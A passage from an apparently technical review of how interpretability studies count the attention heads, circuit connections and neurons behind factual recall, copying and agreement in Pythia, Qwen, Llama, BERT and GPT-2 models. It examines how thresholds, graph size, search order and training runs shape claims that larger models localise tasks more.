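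### One removal or eight in Qwen2.5-0.5B

Venkatesh describes the change from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the larger models as a phase transition, in which factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck. The evidence for this depends on the damage count for Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which the paper gives two values. The count is 1 in the table, but the main text also says that the model needs eight removals.

If the table is right, the damage count is the same at all three sizes, and only the location changes, from layer 4 to layer 0. If eight is right, recall does become more concentrated. The 12.7% accuracy that Qwen2.5-0.5B retained after layers 0 and 4 were removed together also favours eight. If this figure is also a share of all 493 facts, the model lost 77% of its original accuracy, so a single head in layer 4 is unlikely to have destroyed 80%.

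Even then, calling it a phase transition is premature. Three model sizes are too few to show whether a change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters is sudden or gradual. The two models also differ in depth, with 24 and 28 layers.

Venkatesh also argues that Qwen's circuits are more stable than Pythia's, since its damage count and top heads stay the same on per-model and shared facts. But the two sets overlap much more in Qwen, with shared facts making up 70% of Qwen2.5-7B's per-model set and 24% of Pythia-6.9B's. A damage count of 1 also cannot fall further, so part of this stability comes from the choice of facts and the unit of removal.

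### Grouped-query attention as the explanation

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. The Pythia and Qwen results are consistent with this, but Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenisers and training methods, and says that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models.

The prompts also differed, with Pythia completing plain sentences and Qwen answering in a question-and-answer format. That format may require attention to connect the question to the answer position, so removing a head could disrupt how the model handles the format without affecting the stored fact. Running both formats on both families would test this.

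The order of operations within a layer is another possible cause. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so zeroing attention in layer 0 leaves that layer's MLP output unchanged. Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence, so zeroing attention also changes the MLP's input. Early damage could therefore spread further in Qwen2.5 even if every query head had its own keys and values.

LLaMA models also use grouped-query attention, but Choe and colleagues found that their recall centred on early MLPs, while Qwen's centred on early attention. This is evidence against a simple rule that grouped-query attention concentrates recall in early attention. Zeroing attention and MLP outputs gave much the same split as restoring them, except that LLaMA-3.2-3B relied on early attention, as Qwen did. Each knockout zeroed all the attention output at one token across five layers, so the experiment does not give a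 head count to compare with Venkatesh's.

The amount of sharing could still matter. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) lists seven query heads for each key-value head in Qwen2.5-0.5B, six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and four in Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama model has eight key-value heads per layer, so removing one disables an eighth of the layer's attention instead of half, as in the Qwen models. Running Venkatesh's test on Llama would show whether the damage count depends on this ratio. If Llama's count were as high as Pythia's after adjusting for the size of the unit removed, something else about Qwen would have to explain its low count.

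Model families also differ on tasks that don't involve recalling facts. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that Qwen models of different sizes compare numbers using similar circuits with localised attention heads, while other families use different circuits.

A more direct test, which doesn't require training a model from scratch, would be to try converting Pythia-1.4B to grouped-query attention with eight, four or two key-value heads per layer. Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 models with standard attention by averaging the key and value heads within each group, then training for a further 5% of the original number of steps. The converted models performed almost as well as the originals, though T5 has a different overall design from Pythia and Qwen.

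An unconverted copy with the same extra training would be the control. If the damage count, measured in single query heads, fell as more heads shared each value, grouped-query attention would be a likely cause of the low counts in Qwen. If it fell only when the experimenter removed whole groups, the low counts would mostly reflect how much each removal disables.

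## Counting edges and neurons: what the total does to the share

The share of a model's components that a task depends on can fall because fewer of them matter or because the model has more of them. In Venkatesh's Pythia results on shared facts, for example, the share of heads fell even though the damage count rose.

Recovery works the same way. Let R(S) be the part of a behaviour that a set of components S recovers, from 0 for the corrupted run to 1 for the clean run, and let N be the number of components in the model. For a threshold q, such as 80%,

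recovery count k(q) = size of the smallest S with R(S) ≥ q

recovery share s(q) = k(q) / N

Studies that count connections or neurons show how much of a trend can come from their total number, N, and how much can come from the rule for deciding when a set is large enough.

### Copying circuits in five Pythia models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for circuits in five Pythia models, using a copying task rather than factual recall. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. In the corrupted version, other random words replace the repeated five.

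The researchers treated each model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs, in which an edge connects one component to a later component that reads its output. An algorithm called ACDC works backwards from the model's output, replacing each edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the replacement changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The researchers ran ACDC 15 times per model, and the table shows the averages.

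| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Connections in the graph | Connections kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 11,467 | 1,406 | 12.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% |

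The share falls to a seventh of its value from the 70M model to the 410M model, while the count rises almost ninefold. Copying therefore becomes much more localised when measured by share and much less localised when measured by count.

The researchers also ran the search separately on words from four frequency ranges. In the four larger models, the rarest words gave larger circuits than the most common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 2,567 connections for the rarest words and 2,024 for the most common, a difference of 27%. The order was reversed in Pythia-70M, and the effect of frequency was not statistically significant in any model after correction for multiple tests. The experiment tested copying random words, so it is only weak evidence that recalling rare facts takes larger circuits. If recalling them does take larger circuits, testing each model on facts it knows would raise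 the count in larger models, which tend to know rarer facts.

### More parameters but a smaller graph

The share more than doubles from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B, although the second model has over twice as many parameters. The reason is that Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads. With L layers and H heads per layer, the number of connections is

N = 1 + 2L(H + 1) + (H + 1)² × L(L − 1) / 2

Each layer has H + 1 components, counting its MLP. The 1 is the direct connection from the embedding to the output. The middle term counts two connections per component, one from the embedding and one to the output. The last term counts pairs of components in different layers, since Pythia's components run in parallel within a layer and cannot feed one another. For Pythia-1B, this gives 1 + 288 + 9,720 = 10,009, and the formula also matches the totals for the other four models.

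Width does not appear in the formula, so a wider model has more parameters but no more connections. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M but has fewer layers and heads, so its graph has an eighth as many connections. The number of connections kept falls only to about a quarter of the number for Pythia-410M, so the share goes up.

The formula also explains why the share tends to fall in models with more layers and heads. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If each component needed a fixed number of inputs, the number of needed connections would grow only in proportion to the number of components, so the share would shrink.

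The Pythia results come close to this. Dividing the number of kept connections by the number of heads and MLPs gives 7.6, 9.0, 8.8, 6.4 and 5.6, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures differ by a factor of 1.6 at most, while the shares differ by a factor of 11. Most of the trend in the shares therefore comes from the size of the graph.

### Equal thresholds and equal loss

The five circuits also come from different pruning thresholds. The researchers tried 11 thresholds for each model and kept those that gave a good balance of size and accuracy. They then required the circuit to fall within an expected size range for that model, and a person made the final choice. Expectations about size therefore helped determine the sizes in the table.

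The researchers also report how many connections remain one step above and below each chosen threshold. This makes it possible to compare all five models at the same threshold, about 0.00063:

| Model | Connections in the graph | Connections kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 590 | 44.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,396 | 12.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 2,073 | 2.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 1,425 | 14.2% |
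| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2.6% |

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have identical graphs, and at this threshold they keep almost the same number of connections. So do Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, whose graphs are close in size. The share appeared to drop from 410M to 1.4B because the smaller model had a lower threshold, which removes fewer connections.

But circuits found with the same threshold can match their full models to different degrees. ACDC applies the threshold to one connection at a time, and thousands of small changes add up. The researchers measured the total change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the circuit gives the same probabilities as the full model and rises as the probabilities differ more. At the threshold in the table, it was 0.28 in Pythia-160M and 0.50 in Pythia-1.4B.

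A fairer comparison matches the loss first, by choosing circuits that reproduce their models equally well, and only then compares sizes. The circuits that the researchers used to set the thresholds happen to include two pairs that nearly match:

| Model | KL divergence | Accuracy retained | Connections kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.284 | 96.3% | 1,396 | 12.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.285 | 96.8% | 3,444 | 4.3% |
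| Pythia-1B | 0.485 | 94.1% | 939 | 9.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.499 | 94.1% | 2,097 | 2.6% |

In both pairs, the larger model needs more than twice as many connections but a much smaller share of its graph. The second pair is especially useful because both models are 2,048 wide and differ mainly in their numbers of layers and heads. For this task, the number of connections needed grows nearly as fast as the number of components.

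Even after matching, the models differ in the number of prompts used to find their circuits. The researchers used 256 prompts for the two smallest models but fewer for the larger ones so that they would fit into memory, with only 64 for Pythia-1.4B. Using fewer prompts makes the measured effect of each connection noisier, which could change the size of the circuit.

### The order of the search

Nobody can test every set of components, because even 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A published recovery count is therefore the size of the smallest set that one search found.

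Suppose component A and its backup copy each recover 50% of a behaviour, and still only 50% together, while component B recovers another 40%. If we rank components by their separate effects, we add A, then the copy, then B, and need three components to reach 90%. If we instead add whichever component helps most at each step, we add A and then B, and need only two. This second method fails when two components work only as a pair, because neither helps when added first.

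Starting from the full model and removing components, as ACDC does, avoids both problems in this example, but the resulting set depends on the search order. The search removes whichever of A and the copy it reaches first and keeps the other, so the count is two either way.

A second search with fresh prompts from the same frequency range found a circuit that shared about 89% of its connections with the first in Pythia-70M and about 56% in Pythia-1.4B, assuming the two circuits were equal in size. In the four larger models, circuits from different frequency ranges still worked well on one another's prompts. A larger model may therefore have more alternative circuits for the same task, and the size of a single circuit does not measure how many there are.

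The method for scoring connections can matter even more. The researchers also tried EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits retained 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size retained 79% to 99%. To retain half of their accuracy with EAP-IG, the largest models needed three to five times as many connections, or 14% to 27% of the graph. Replacing ACDC with EAP-IG would therefore raise the recovery counts of large models more than those of small ones.

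A count also depends on which connections the experimenter leaves active during the test. Many studies select certain connections but then keep every outgoing connection of the components involved. In the Pythia models, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes this easier test may have far more active connections than reported.

### Neurons for subject–verb agreement

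Neuron counts can vary just as much between training runs of a single model. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". This is a grammatical task that does not involve recalling facts. They tested one run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds.

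They ranked every MLP neuron at the subject by an estimate of its effect on the verb, then tested the top k neurons for necessity and sufficiency. To test necessity, they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappeared. To test sufficiency, they inserted activations from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, and compared the resulting shift towards the other verb with the shift from changing the subject itself. Their main count, k50, is the smallest k that scores at least 50% on both tests.

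| Model at the end of training | k50 | Share of all MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, lowest of eight runs | 6 | 0.006% |
| Pythia-410M, median of eight runs | 14 | 0.014% |
| Pythia-410M, highest of eight runs | 58 | 0.059% |
| Pythia-1B, one run | 31 | 0.024% |

The table leaves out two Pythia-410M runs whose training became unstable; their counts were 30 and 255. Among the other eight, the highest count is almost ten times the lowest, and Pythia-1B's count falls between them. With only one run of each model, a researcher could have found that the larger model needs five times as many neurons or about half as many. Most comparisons of factual recall across model sizes use one run per size, so they cannot rule out differences this large between runs of the same size.

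The stage of training matters too. In Pythia-1B, k50 fell from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 31 at step 143,000, although the model was already 99.0% accurate at the earlier step and 94.8% at the later one. This complicates comparing a small model with an earlier checkpoint of a large one that predicts text equally well, because the checkpoint might need more neurons due to having had less training, whatever its size.

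Yao and colleagues also plotted the counts for thresholds of 30% and 70%. Both broadly fell during training, as k50 did. But in Pythia-1B, the 70% count rose between step 50,000 and the final checkpoint at step 143,000, while k50 fell from 41 to 31, so whether the circuit was still shrinking depends on the threshold. Yao and colleagues think the 70% count rose because the final model relies more on neurons at the end of the prompt, which a count at the subject leaves out.

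Even within a single model, the neuron count can change depending on which parts the circuit includes. Yao and colleagues later built a circuit for Pythia-1B by hand from one attention head and 18 neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the end of the prompt. It scored 78% for necessity and 83% for sufficiency, while the search at the subject alone needed 31 neurons to reach 50%. A small neuron count may therefore mean only that the circuit also contains a powerful attention head.

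Small counts of neurons seem less sensitive to the ranking method than large ones. When Yao and colleagues changed how their estimate handled effects that pass through later MLPs, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. The k50 values are still approximate, because they tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. A count of 31, for example, means that 16 neurons were too few and 32 were enough.

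### Four neurons or three hundred for a fact

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reported an early and much smaller count, an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words. That is about 0.01% of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons.

To find these neurons, they put each fact into several differently worded prompts and scored every MLP neuron at the blank. The score adds up how the right answer's probability responds as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. For each prompt, they kept neurons with at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for more than a threshold percentage of the prompts. They started this threshold at 70% and adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five.

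The figure of 4.13 therefore comes largely from the stopping rule. If researchers applied the same rule to a model with ten times as many neurons, the average would still be between two and five, and the share would drop to roughly a tenth of its original value. Larger models would then appear to store each fact in a smaller part of the network, whether or not they did.

Dai and colleagues also applied the rule to a simpler ranking, by how active each neuron was, and got 3.96 neurons per fact. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by an average of only 1.47% of its original value. Zeroing the neurons from their main method lowered it by 29.03%, so two sets of nearly equal size can have very different effects.

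Damaging even the better set left more than two thirds of the probability intact, so the set is much smaller than the number of neurons that would have to be damaged to destroy the fact. Facts also share neurons. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capital cities, had an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons in common.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used a much larger set. They studied GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They scored each neuron by how much its output raised the answer's log probability, and counted neurons inside attention heads as well as MLP neurons.

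For each question, they zeroed the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 MLP neurons. This lowered the right answer's probability by 99.2% in GPT-2 Large and 99.6% in Llama-7B. They chose 200 and 100 because the scores of those neurons added up to roughly the total for all neurons of each kind. They did not search for the smallest set that would lower the probability this much.

Positive and negative scores largely cancel in that total. In Llama-7B, the scores of all MLP neurons sum to about 4.2, averaged over the six kinds of answer, while the positive scores alone sum to about 76. The top 100 neurons contribute 6.3, or 8% of the positive total. Removing these neurons destroys the answer, but keeping only them might not preserve it, so 300 is an upper limit on a damage count, not an estimate of the recovery count.

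Using 300 neurons in both models also makes the share smaller in the model with more neurons. GPT-2 Large has 230,400 attention and MLP neurons and Llama-7B has 483,328, so the share falls from 0.13% to 0.06%.

A smaller test, which zeroed only the top ten MLP neurons, is a little more informative. It lowered the answer's probability by about half in both models, from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. However, the models come from different families and were tested on different sets of questions.

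When Yu and Ananiadou instead zeroed the ten most active MLP neurons, the right answer's probability rose from 7.1% to 8.6% in GPT-2 Large and from 21.5% to 22.9% in Llama-7B. They suggest that some highly active neurons promote competing answers. A count based on activity alone could therefore include neurons that make the right answer less likely.

### Random sets of the same size

A common check on a selected set is to compare it with random sets of the same size. Yu and Ananiadou found that zeroing 300 random neurons lowered the probability by only about 0.1%. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets with the same number of connections.

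Beating random sets of connections becomes easier as the circuit's share shrinks. Suppose copying requires a particular chain of three connections. A random set with 30.9% of the connections, as in Pythia-70M, contains the whole chain about 3% of the time. A random set with 2.8%, as in Pythia-1.4B, contains it about 0.002% of the time. Beating random sets by a wider margin in the larger model would therefore not show that its circuit is more localised.

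Li and Subramani's comparison with components chosen for other tasks is a harder test. Yu and Ananiadou ran a similar one with attention heads. They zeroed the 1% of heads that mattered most for one kind of answer (seven in GPT-2 Large and ten in Llama-7B). The probability of that kind of answer fell by 53.3% in GPT-2 Large and 48.2% in Llama-7B, compared with 9.5% and 8.7% for unrelated kinds. This is better evidence that the heads are specific to certain kinds of knowledge, although not to single facts.

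### Neurons and weights

A neuron also has more weights in a wider model. In a standard MLP, each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every dimension of the residual stream, or 2d weights at width d, excluding the bias. Four neurons have 6,144 weights in BERT-base (width 768) and 12,800 in GPT-2 XL (width 1,600).

Llama models use gated MLPs, in which a third matrix controls how strongly each neuron responds. Each neuron has 3d weights, where d is the model's width. Llama-7B has a width of 4,096, so four of its neurons hold 49,152 weights. The same number of neurons can therefore hold very different numbers of weights in different models.

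Each neuron has more weights in a wider model, which affects counts more than shares. All the MLP neurons in one model have the same number of weights, so 0.01% of the neurons hold 0.01% of the MLP's neuron weights, whatever the width. Connections also differ in size between models. One connection carries 2,048 numbers per token in Pythia-1.4B and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

The choice of unit can decide the result of a comparison. Yu and Ananiadou's 300 neurons hold about 768,000 weights in GPT-2 Large and 2.9 million in Llama-7B. The number of neurons is the same in both models, but in Llama-7B they hold nearly four times as many weights and make up half as large a share of all neurons.
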